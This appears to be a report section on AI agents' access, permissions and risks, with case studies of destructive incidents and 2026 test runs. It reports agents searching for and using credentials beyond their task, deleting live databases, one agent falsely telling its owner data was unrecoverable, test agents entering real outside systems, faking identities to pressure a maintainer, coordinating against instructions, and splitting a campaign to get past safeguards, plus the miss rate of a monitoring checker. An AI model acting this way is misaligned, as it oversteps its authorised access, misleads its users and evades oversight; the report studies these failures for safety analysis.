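A single announcement can also start a more serious chain of events. In September 2022 a British government budget sent bond prices down, and pension funds that had used leverage had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices lower still. The Bank of England started buying bonds five days later. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced losses on its bonds, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank within two days. Both announcements were true and exposed weaknesses that had built up over years.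 A false message would have to affect an institution that was already that fragile, and people would have to believe it for days.

These market cases are therefore evidence that one short action can affect millions of people, but only weak evidence that a few minutes are enough to cause a catastrophe. A false headline does not destroy a factory or a harvest, and even in a severe crisis most of the harm would come from lost jobs and reduced lending over the following months, while governments and central banks tried to limit the damage. An attack could be harder to contain if it also stopped banks from seeing prices or making payments, as an outage on the scale of CrowdStrike's might, but none of these cases involved that combination.

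## Permissions, credentials and money in the hands of agents

Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute because it had connected a faulty program to the stock market and authorized it to trade in the firm's name. AI agents get most of their access the same way, from people who connect them to systems and give them passwords, keys and payment details. Before an agent starts work, those people have largely determined how much damage it could do.

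### How agents inherit their users' access

The easiest way to set up an agent is to run it under its user's own account. A coding agent on a programmer's laptop can then usually read and change the same files as the programmer. The laptop may also store a database password, the keys to the company's cloud servers and a deployment token, which lets software release new code to customers. The agent may be able to use all of these, even if the programmer only wanted help with a spelling mistake on a web page.

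Office workers who build agents often give them their own access too. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026) describes data collected from customers of Nudge Security, which sells tools for tracking such software. Among organisations with at least one agent, the median had seven. Many of these agents ran on the credentials of the employee who built them, so an agent built by a sales manager could reach whatever the manager could. The company's logs would attribute the agent's actions to the manager, and the agent might keep its access after the manager changed jobs. *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), by the software company Gravitee, reports a survey of 900 senior technology leaders in which only 17% of organisations gave each agent its own identity.

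An employee's account is a poor limit on an agent because people collect permissions over the years and seldom use most of them. An agent that gets stuck may try whatever access it finds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example, based on the company's incident log, of an agent that hit a login error during a task and began searching for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

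Each tool that an owner connects to an agent adds to the agent's total permissions. *MCP-38* (2026) lists the threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. One is that a tool for summarising email may also have permission to send and delete messages. Anyone who manipulates an agent with several tools gains the combined permissions of those tools.

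Users could in principle block a harmful action by refusing permission for it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. But users accept 93% of the requests, and Anthropic has found that many stop paying close attention. Some turn the requests off or set rules that always allow broad types of command. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* that 70% of organisations let agents act without a person's approval and only 49% can audit every action their agents take.

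### Standing permission, least privilege and blast radius

A standing permission stays valid even when no one is using it. Many agents get one when an employee clicks "allow" to let an AI tool read email or files, and it lasts until someone cancels it. In a survey by the security company Delinea, 42% of IT and security leaders had no automatic way to remove an agent's access at the end of a session, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* (2026).

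Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over twelve weeks. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) reports that about 76% of the enabled agents still had their credentials but had not run for 60 days. Some agents run only once a quarter, so this figure overstates how many had been forgotten. But 44% had not run for 180 days, and 19% of all the agents used keys that never expired. Only 6% of the organisations in Gravitee's survey could withdraw a rogue agent's access within an hour.

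The principle of least privilege is that every person or program should have only the permissions its task requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Companies usually apply it by job role, because issuing an employee new permissions for every task would be impractical. Finer limits are more practical for agents because their tasks arrive as text. A program can read the task and work out which permissions to issue when the work begins.

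Most organisations grant far more access than the work requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one company's analysis, which found that accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-sharing site GitHub had more permissions than they needed. These figures cover people and ordinary programs, but agents often work through such accounts. If an account normally uses 1% of its permissions, an agent running under it has about a hundred permissions for every one the work requires. Excess permissions remain partly because their holders rarely use them, so nobody notices a problem.

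Owners can't rely on an agent to judge which permissions it needs. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reviews a test in which leading models withheld access that a task required and granted access that it didn't. Many organisations don't seem to check permissions themselves either. Only 43% of those with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review, according to Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*.

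A credential's blast radius is everything that someone could damage with it, by mistake or on purpose. It can be much larger than any one owner expects. Hundreds of companies had each decided to connect one AI chat tool, Drift, to their accounts with Salesforce, which stores customer records. In 2025, attackers stole the access these companies had granted to Drift and used it to take data from their accounts.

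Many of these surveys come from companies that sell ways to control agents and so benefit if the problem looks large. Some cover only the company's own customers. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) takes its figure from a survey by the research firm EMA, but an out-of-scope action could be anything from opening the wrong folder to damaging a live system. The surveys are better evidence that agents commonly have broad, long-lasting access than that this access often causes serious harm.

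### Context, affordances and permissions as levers

Stix and colleagues' playbook on loss of control builds on the same idea. Researchers do not agree on which abilities an AI system would need to cause a loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Stix and colleagues therefore concentrate on three things that people can change without settling those questions:

- **Deployment context** is the combination of what the system does and where it does it. An AI system that transcribes an army's old documents and one that helps the army select targets are in the same environment, but a malfunction in the second would be far more serious.
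- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities that let the system affect the world, such as an internet connection, an email account or the ability to run code.
- **Permissions** are what the system may do through those affordances. It might be able to open a social media site, for example, but have no right to post there.

They call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could cause severe harm and if complexity and too little time to respond would help the failure spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the armed forces and AI research itself. They would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. For other uses, owners should weigh the value of each extra permission against the oversight they would lose. An agent with permission to run any code on a machine, for example, can act without its user knowing.

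Suppose a company controls the heating in 2 million homes over the internet. In January, an engineer asks an agent to switch off the 40 heating controllers in an empty test building. The agent leaves the building's name out of its command, so the command applies to every controller its credential covers.

| Permission | Controllers switched off | Homes without heating | Visits needed if each controller must be reset by hand |
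|---|---|---|---|
| Test building only | 40 | None | None, since the engineer wanted them off |
| One region | 60,000 | 60,000 | 30 days' work for 100 technicians |
| Whole network | 2 million | 2 million | 1,000 days' work for 100 technicians |

The last column assumes that each technician can visit 20 homes a day. The company could hire more people, but the heating might still be off for weeks in the coldest part of the year, and some people could die.

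The mistake, the time it takes and the skill it requires are the same in every row. If the agent makes this mistake once in 1,000 commands, the average command cuts off 60 homes with the regional permission and 2,000 with the national one. Narrowing the permission from the whole network to one region reduces that average as much as making the agent 33 times less likely to make the mistake. A better model with a longer time horizon might leave out the building's name less often, but each time it did, as many homes would lose their heating.

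The other two levers would also work here. The company could change the affordance so that the tool could lower the temperature by no more than two degrees. The mistaken command would then be a nuisance, even if it reached the whole network. The company could also change the context by letting the agent do this work only in July, when few people would notice the mistake. Either change would make the agent less useful, which is the main reason to expect companies to resist such limits.

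### Agents with payment and trading rights

Giving an agent money is especially risky because completed payments can be hard to reverse. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, point out that a filter can stop a harmful sentence but cannot undo a transaction. When an agent's plan is reasonable but its action is wrong, the most common cause is that it gave a tool incorrect details, which in a payment could mean sending money to the wrong account.

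In one documented case, a user told Operator, an OpenAI agent that can use websites, only to find the cheapest option for a purchase. Operator bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to get consent before buying anything. Stix and colleagues class this as a "deviation", a failure that does limited harm and is easy to contain. But it is good evidence that training an agent to ask first does not reliably limit its spending. A spending limit works only if the bank or payment company refuses any payment above it, whatever the agent sends.

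It also matters whether a spending limit applies per payment, per day or per account. An agent limited only by a cap of $1,000 per payment could spend $86.4 million in a day by making one payment every second. A daily cap of $5,000 would limit its losses over a three-day weekend to $15,000. But 200 agents that each had that daily cap and shared an account could lose $3 million over the same weekend, so the account needs a cap too.

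Trading rights are harder to limit because a trader can lose more than it has spent. Knight Capital had sold shares it did not own, so its loss depended on the cost of buying them back. The Financial Stability Board's findings on autonomous trading suggest that few agents yet have such rights.

A billion-dollar loss is unlikely to come from an agent's own wallet, since few owners would put that much in one. Access to an institution's payment system is more dangerous. The Bangladesh Bank thieves ordered $951 million of payments in one night by sending instructions in the central bank's name.

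### Access granted and access gained

In all these examples, people grant the access, on purpose or by neglect. An agent may also gain access that nobody meant it to have. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's test agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them, which led other organisations to look for similar cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, Claude models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. The models were supposed to break into made-up companies in a simulation and had been told they had no internet connection, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

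The damage seems to have been small, but it reached people who had nothing to do with the tests:

- Claude Opus 4.7 entered one company's systems in four separate runs and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 made harmful software publicly available for about an hour, and it ran on 15 real computers. One belonged to a security company that the agent had not known existed, and the agent then got further into that company's systems.
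- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application.

The models responded differently when their targets began to look real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real but continued. Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. The research model, the newest of the three, stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic finds this pattern hopeful but warns against concluding much from three incidents with different tasks.

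Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misaligned AI, because the models were doing their assigned task and mostly believed nothing was real. This is the company's judgment of its own models, and it fits the Opus 4.7 runs less well than the others. The distinction matters little to an outside organisation. The earliest incident dates from April, and the two organisations Anthropic was initially able to reach had not noticed anything by late July.

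By contrast, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access in the tests it described in August. It also switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to see what the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

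In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It created false identities to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, and the agents did not break out of its isolated test systems. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of a security alert on 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began. By then one agent had left messages and accounts in public that later agents found and used, so they did not have to gain the same access themselves.

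Agents took or attempted unsanctioned actions in 8% of AISI's runs, and entered outside systems in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed. Open internet access may explain part of this difference, but the figures measure different things. AISI counted attempts as well as successes, and some of its agents had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

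### Whether narrow permissions limit the damage

The best argument for relying on permissions is that an agent cannot misuse a credential that does not exist. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* concludes that this protection should hold however capable agents become. If so, it would hold for any time horizon. The AISI incident partly supports this, because the agent did not have permission to add code to the project without someone else's approval. But AISI warns that the margin was sometimes narrow and that human vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, prevented the worst outcomes.

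The argument covers the credential that an owner withholds, but an agent may find another or open its own account. In the test where Mythos 5 released harmful software, it needed a phone number to open an email account, and it tried several ways to get money for one and failed. It then found a free email provider, so its lack of money only delayed it. Anthropic also reports that its models used only basic techniques to enter the three organisations, so an agent's real limits may depend on how well strangers protect their systems.

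Some safeguards leave the credential in place and check how the agent uses it. Anthropic built a checker for Claude Code that uses a second model to review risky actions before they happen. It blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved.

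The checker stops an agent after three blocked actions in a row. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, an agent that kept trying unauthorised actions would succeed before being stopped about 43% of the time. A checker like this is therefore much better than no check, but it gives less protection than withholding the credential.

Stix and colleagues expect their framework to weaken as economic pressure and persuasive AI systems lead people to give agents more access. Economic pressure seems the more immediate threat, since organisations already freely share their employees' access with agents.

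Narrow permissions should work best against accidents, because an agent that isn't looking for a way around a limit will usually stay inside it. An agent that treats limits as obstacles first has to find a way to wider access, so its time horizon matters again. The 2026 tests show that this preparation can be short when the target is poorly protected. But the successful runs reached only a few companies' data and a small number of computers, so they don't show that agents could gain control of a system that millions of people depend on.

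Even a small chance of getting around a limit can account for most of the remaining danger. Suppose the heating company's agent has permission only for the test building, but in one run in 1,000 it finds and uses the credential for the whole network. On average, its mistaken command would cut off 2,000 homes, a thirtieth of the number with the regional permission, and all of that harm would come from the rare runs in which the limit failed. The company could make such runs less likely by keeping that credential off every machine the agent can reach, which it can do without knowing how capable the agent is.

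## Destructive actions by coding and operations agents, 2024 to 2026

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. While working on something else, the agent had found a token, a digital key to the company's cloud hosting account, that PocketOS had left in a file on a developer's computer. It used the token to delete the database. Nobody had attacked PocketOS or asked the agent to delete anything.

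Accidents with coding and operations agents show how much an agent can destroy in seconds with access it already has or can easily find. Detailed public accounts begin in 2025. Docker, which makes tools for running software, reviewed serious incidents with coding agents from October 2024 onwards, but the three accidental deletions that the Japanese technology site @IT describes in its coverage all happened in 2025.

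### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Crane, the company's founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* two days after the deletion. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a popular coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a credential didn't match, the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token that would let it do this, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request to Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. Crane puts the time at nine seconds, which seems to cover the deletion but not the search for the token.

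The volume held the live database and its backups. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS's newest usable backup was three months old, so Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says Railway never warned him that it could also delete storage. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, points out that the company offered narrower tokens but concedes that its website did not make the choice obvious. Both agree that the token gave access to far more than the job required.

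Railway keeps copies at another site in case a data centre fails, and Abdelwahab reports that it recovered all the customer's data. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) dates the recovery to two days after the deletion. The lasting loss was therefore a weekend of emergency work, although after 30 hours Railway still could not tell Crane whether he would get any data back.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A language model writes such an explanation afterwards, from the text in its context window, so the explanation need not match what caused the action, though Crane treats it as a confession. The guess the agent described does fit the events, but there is better evidence that written instructions not to run destructive commands failed to stop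 the agent from running one.

Railway already gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that the company has extended this delay to deletions requested by programs. The same delay would have saved the database in April, because Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

### SaaStr's database and the false report that it was gone

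In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, spent nine days building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He described what he wanted and the agent wrote the code. SaaStr reports that the agent then deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, with eleven warnings in capital letters.

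When its queries returned no data, the agent issued destructive commands. These reached the live records because Replit used a single database for both testing and real use, which SaaStr had not realised.

Afterwards the agent told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, which was false. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. SaaStr describes the agent's statement as deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so ignorance could explain the statement just as well. Either way, an owner who believed it might have given up on data that still existed.

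Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within 72 hours he announced that Replit would automatically separate test databases from live ones.

### Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage

Four unnamed people told the Financial Times that part of Amazon's cloud business stopped working for 13 hours in mid-December 2025 after Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, chose to delete the environment it was working on and rebuild it. According to The Decoder's summary of their account, engineers had let Kiro make some changes with a human operator's permissions, and nobody else had to approve what it did. @IT adds that the engineers wanted to fix a minor bug. Amazon disputes that Kiro was to blame.

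Amazon says the cause was "user error" because an employee's role had the wrong permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. In a statement quoted by PC Gamer, Amazon says the region is in mainland China. Amazon also denies the newspaper's report of a second outage.

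These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon explains why a deletion was possible but does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The newspaper's sources explain why the deletion happened. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in blaming the permissions, but it now requires a second person to review access to live systems, which suggests that permissions did matter.

### The 48,218 files and the lost television season

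The evidence for two later cases is much weaker. In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim rests on that post, which is no longer online, according to TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*. The speed is believable, since one command can delete a folder and everything in it. @IT describes a similar report from December 2025, in which a user asked Claude Code to tidy up the packages in an old project. The agent's deletion command covered the user's entire home directory, including saved passwords, and the user could not recover the data.

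In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had erased the finished edit of a reality series, *The Challenge Sverige*, five weeks before its scheduled premiere. Unnamed sources told the newspaper that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the company's server. Aftonbladet put the loss at several hundred days of work, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

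TV4 confirms the loss but denies that AI caused it. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4 first blamed a technical fault and said it knew nothing about AI involvement. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the main problem was that Mastiff's backup had failed. Later that day, TV4 announced that its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI.

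A careless instruction to an AI tool could be consistent with both that finding and the newspaper's story, but so could an employee deleting the files without any AI. The case is therefore poor evidence about agents, though it clearly illustrates the harm a failed backup can cause. The raw footage survived, so editors can edit the season again.

### A fix that would have been fine on a test system

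| Case | Time taken | Access | Loss | Recovery | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr, July 2025 | Not reported | Live database, also used for testing | About 2,400 records | Data recovered | Owner's account; Replit accepts the deletion |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Not reported for the deletion | An operator's permissions | One service in one region for 13 hours | Service restored | Unnamed sources; Amazon disputes the cause |
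| PocketOS, April 2026 | Nine seconds | Whole hosting account | Three months of records | Data recovered in two days | Owner and hosting company agree on the main facts |
| Developer's files, September 2026 | 103 seconds | A live project | 48,218 files | Unknown | One post, no longer online |
| Swedish series, October 2026 | Not reported | A production server, according to unnamed sources | Several hundred days of editing | Editors must start again from raw footage | Broadcaster says AI was not the cause |

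In the best-documented accidents, an agent with wide access was doing ordinary work, met an obstacle such as a mismatched credential or an empty result, and tried to clear it with a command that destroyed data or a service. Engineers often delete a faulty test system and rebuild it, because that can be quicker than finding the fault. The agents at PocketOS and SaaStr, and Kiro if the newspaper's sources are right, made a similar choice on a live system. Their mistake was mainly about which system they were changing, so it did not take much skill or a long plan.

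People make the same mistake. At GitLab, a site where programmers store code, an engineer ran a deletion command on the wrong server and lost about 300 gigabytes despite stopping it within seconds. None of the staff's backups worked, according to Voss. Recovery took about eighteen hours and relied on a copy someone had made earlier that day for unrelated work. About six hours of users' data was permanently lost.

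The PocketOS agent also searched for a credential when it lacked permission to delete a volume, whereas an engineer would probably have asked a colleague. It found the token on a machine it was already using, which is far easier than breaking into a company from outside. It therefore gained wider access within an ordinary episode, without the long preparation that the attackers in Ukraine needed.

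### What Cyera's 188 cases can and cannot measure

Cyera, a company that sells data security software, has tried to count such accidents. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, began with 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, news stories and developers' forums. They verified 344 that were relevant to companies, and in 188 of those an AI system did harm with no attacker involved. They class 137 incidents as real-world damage:

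- 65 deletions of data, files or code
- 30 disruptions to services
- 23 hidden errors, such as invented records that looked real
- 19 financial losses

These counts are inconsistent. Alongside the 137 incidents, Halamish and Tokarev list 59 breaches of access rules and 22 exposures of data, a total of 218. If the categories describe the 188 cases, at least 30 were counted twice, and if they describe the 344, at least 126 have no category. The chart in the same report shows 69 deletions and only 10 financial losses, and its bars add up to 138. Deletions therefore make up 50%, 37% or 20% of incidents, depending on whether the total is 137, 188 or 344. It is safer to conclude only that deletion was the most common kind of serious damage and that there were several dozen cases.

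Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. If those 27 are among the 188 and few cases are older, the monthly number of reports rose about tenfold. They attribute the rise to tools that companies allowed to act unattended, rather than to new models. That explanation fits the argument that access matters more than ability, but growth in the number of people using agents, or public interest in stories about them, could have produced the same rise.

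Public reports miss many minor accidents because a company that loses a database and quietly restores it has little reason to tell anyone. The average reported case therefore looks worse than the average real one. Companies probably keep some serious losses private too, to protect their reputations. Reports also miss errors that nobody has noticed, and Halamish and Tokarev acknowledge that they almost certainly undercounted these. Programmers report problems on public sites more readily than office workers do, which may partly explain why coding agents dominate the list.

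The sorting relied on prompts to Claude Opus 4.7, followed by manual review. The descriptions favour the more alarming version of events. Halamish and Tokarev write that the damage is "usually irreversible", but PocketOS, their opening example, had recovered its data weeks before they published. They also attribute the Amazon outage to the agent without mentioning Amazon's denial.

Counts like this cannot give an accident rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed over the same period. If they completed a million tasks, 188 accidents would be alarming, but if they completed a billion, that total would be very low.

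Surveys avoid some of the selection bias because they ask companies directly. The security company Trellix surveyed 600 security chiefs. Those who had dealt with an incident involving someone or something inside the company attributed 28% of incidents, on average, to AI systems and 43% to careless or accidental actions by people, according to Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026). In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 65% of organisations had had a security incident involving agents within a year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms*. Of those, 35% lost money, or about 23% of all the organisations.

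Neither figure measures how much money anyone lost. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* reports that a vendor of agent security tools paid for the alliance's survey, which had 418 respondents. Based on the surveys, agent accidents are likely common in large companies, but people's own mistakes still seem to cause more incidents.

### From lost databases to billion-dollar losses

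Nobody has published a dollar figure for any of the five cases in the table. The Swedish loss may be the largest. If it came to 500 days of work at $500 a day, the cost would be $250,000, which is 1/4,000 of the $1 billion threshold in the state laws and 1/400,000 of Karnofsky's $100 billion. If all 188 of Cyera's cases had cost that much, the total would be $47 million, less than 5% of the $1 billion threshold. Killing 100 million people would require a different kind of harm from losing records, so these losses can't be scaled up to estimate the risk of that many deaths.

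One could try to extrapolate statistically, because accident losses often consist of many small cases and a few enormous ones. A common formula for this is

P(loss > x) = 0.1 × (x / $100,000)^(−a)

The formula assumes that one accident in ten costs more than $100,000, and *a* sets how quickly larger losses become rarer. If *a* is 1, one accident in 100,000 would exceed $1 billion, and the chance of seeing at least one such accident among 188 would be about 0.2%. If *a* is 0.5, one accident in 1,000 would exceed $1 billion, and the chance would be about 17%. Too few public reports include a cost to show which value of *a* is closer to the truth. The formula also assumes that the largest accidents come from the same process as the small ones, but a billion-dollar accident would probably need an agent with much wider access than any in the table.

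These accidents are a better guide to how quickly an agent can do damage than to how much damage it can do, since deleting a storage volume can take seconds whether it holds a rental firm's bookings or a hospital's records. Claude Opus 4.6, the model at PocketOS, had a 12-hour time horizon, but the deletion was a far shorter task.

Boundaries that other people had built limited the size of each loss. PocketOS's token did not reach Railway's other customers, and Amazon's interruption stayed within one region. An accident on the scale of the state thresholds would require a credential that crosses such boundaries, as CrowdStrike's update service did. Agents may eventually hold such credentials, but none is known to have held one in the accidents so far.

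PocketOS also recovered its data when nobody was trying to prevent it. The agent had no reason to look for Railway's offsite copies, but an attacker would probably have looked for them first.

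## Building long projects from many short episodes

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database found the token it needed on a computer it was already using. An agent that had to break into a well-defended organisation might need weeks of work, far more than current models can do reliably in one episode. But companies finish projects that last longer than any one employee stays, because people write things down and brief their replacements. If agents can do the same, they may be able to complete projects longer than a model's time horizon by splitting them into pieces that fit within it.

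### How work passes from one episode to the next

The simplest tool is a file of notes. Before its episode ends, an agent writes down what it has done, what failed and what it would try next, and the next agent reads the file before starting. A task list is a stricter version, with one job per line, where agents mark finished jobs. A new agent can then take the next unfinished job without knowing much about the rest of the project.

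When an agent's context window fills up, some scaffolds condense its earlier text into a summary. Each new summary starts from the last one, so each one loses more detail. If every summary kept 95% of the details that later work needed, only about 36% would remain after twenty summaries. Text saved in a file keeps all its details, including any mistakes, which a new agent has little reason to doubt.

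A planner agent can also divide up a project and give each piece to a worker agent with an empty context window. The planner reads only the workers' results, so it can direct far more work than would fit in its own window. Other agents can review the results, and a reviewer that has not seen a worker's reasoning is less likely to repeat that worker's mistakes.

Running many workers at once saves time only when the pieces of the work don't depend on one another, as in METR's example of a thousand separate mathematics problems.

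Hand-offs also take time, because each new agent has to catch up. If agents split a 2,000-hour project into 16-hour episodes and spent the first four hours of each reading, they would need 167 episodes instead of 125. With five-hour episodes, they would spend four fifths of their time catching up and need 2,000 episodes. A longer horizon therefore helps even when agents can pass work on.

### The arithmetic of steps and retries

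Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. With one try per step, its chance of completing all ten is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With up to five tries per step, and if somebody always notices a failure, its chance of completing a step rises to 97% and its chance of finishing the project to 73%. The general formula is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

where p is the chance of success per try, k is the number of tries allowed and n is the number of steps. A successful project would take about 18 tries on average, less than twice the work of getting everything right the first time.

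The 73% holds only if failures are harmless. A failure could end the project if nobody notices it and later steps build on it, if it alerts an opponent who shuts the project down, or if it does something irreversible, such as spending the last of the money. The table shows what happens to the ten-step project if each failed try has some chance of ending it.

| Chance that a failed try ends the project | Up to five tries per step | Up to ten tries per step |
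|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 99% |
| 10% | 32% | 38% |
| 20% | 15% | 16% |
| 50% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Extra tries help a great deal when failures cost nothing, but very little once one failure in five is fatal.

The same arithmetic changes the odds of the 2,000-hour project, which earlier looked as unlikely as winning 125 coin tosses in a row. If agents could split it into 125 steps of 16 hours each, and could try each step up to ten times without a failure ending the project, they would have an 89% chance of finishing. If 1% of failures ended the project, the chance would fall to 26%, and if 5% did, to about 1 in 500. For a long project, how often a failure ends the project matters at least as much as the model's horizon.

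Retries suit software because it is usually easy to tell when a program doesn't work. An agent trying to win an official's trust might not learn for months that it had failed. Fraud teams and security staff also look for failed attempts, so an agent working against them would be in the lower rows of the table.

Retries don't help with a step that the model can never do, like the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time in METR's tests. If each step had a 10% chance of being impossible for the model, about 65% of ten-step projects would contain at least one such step. Chaining also can't reduce the horizon a project needs below its irreducible horizon.

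Splitting a harmful project can also make it harder to recognise, because each worker sees only a small piece that may look innocent. According to Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the hackers who used Claude against about 30 organisations divided their campaign among sub-agents to get past safeguards.

### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

The best-documented benign example is the rewriting of Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs that people download more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He did this in eleven days with about 50 automated workflows running Claude. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that it would have taken a small team a full year, which is about 6,000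 hours of work if the team has three people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in the result looking good.

The old program had 535,496 lines in 1,448 files, averaging about 370 lines each. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns from one language to the other, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other agents wrote a second guide on how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. Every later agent could work from both guides.

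Sumner tested the method on three files before starting on the rest. For each file, one agent translated the code, two reviewers looked for errors and a fourth agent made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

About two minutes into the full run, some agents issued commands that hid or discarded changes other agents were working on. Sumner had Claude add a rule against such commands, then split the work among four copies of the project with 16 agents on each. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished translating in about two days, but none of the code would run. They then fixed about 1,600 errors in roughly 12 hours. Most of the eleven days therefore went into making the new code work and tidying it up.

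Willison (2026), an independent software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, which uses Bun. He took this as a sign that the new version of Bun was already running on millions of devices.

Almost everything about the project made failures easy to recover from. The old program showed what each piece of new code should do, and a test suite with a million checks worked equally well for both languages. Agents could undo most mistakes, and nobody was trying to stop them. Bun is therefore good evidence that, under these conditions, thousands of hours of work can be divided into short pieces.

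It is much weaker evidence that agents can direct such a project themselves. Sumner decided to translate everything at once, watched the workflows for most of the eleven days and changed them when they went wrong, so the agents only had to work on their own long enough to handle one file or error at a time.

Agents also do worse when they have to negotiate over shared work. Arguing Agile's podcast episode *AI is a Poor Team-Player* reports that in a Stanford test called CooperBench, agents collaborating on coding tasks did about 50% worse than one agent alone, even though they could chat constantly. Sumner's agents mostly avoided this problem because each had its own files and followed the same written rules.

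### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's test agents organised a project with no human supervisor and against their instructions. OpenAI let outside investigators Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the records. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

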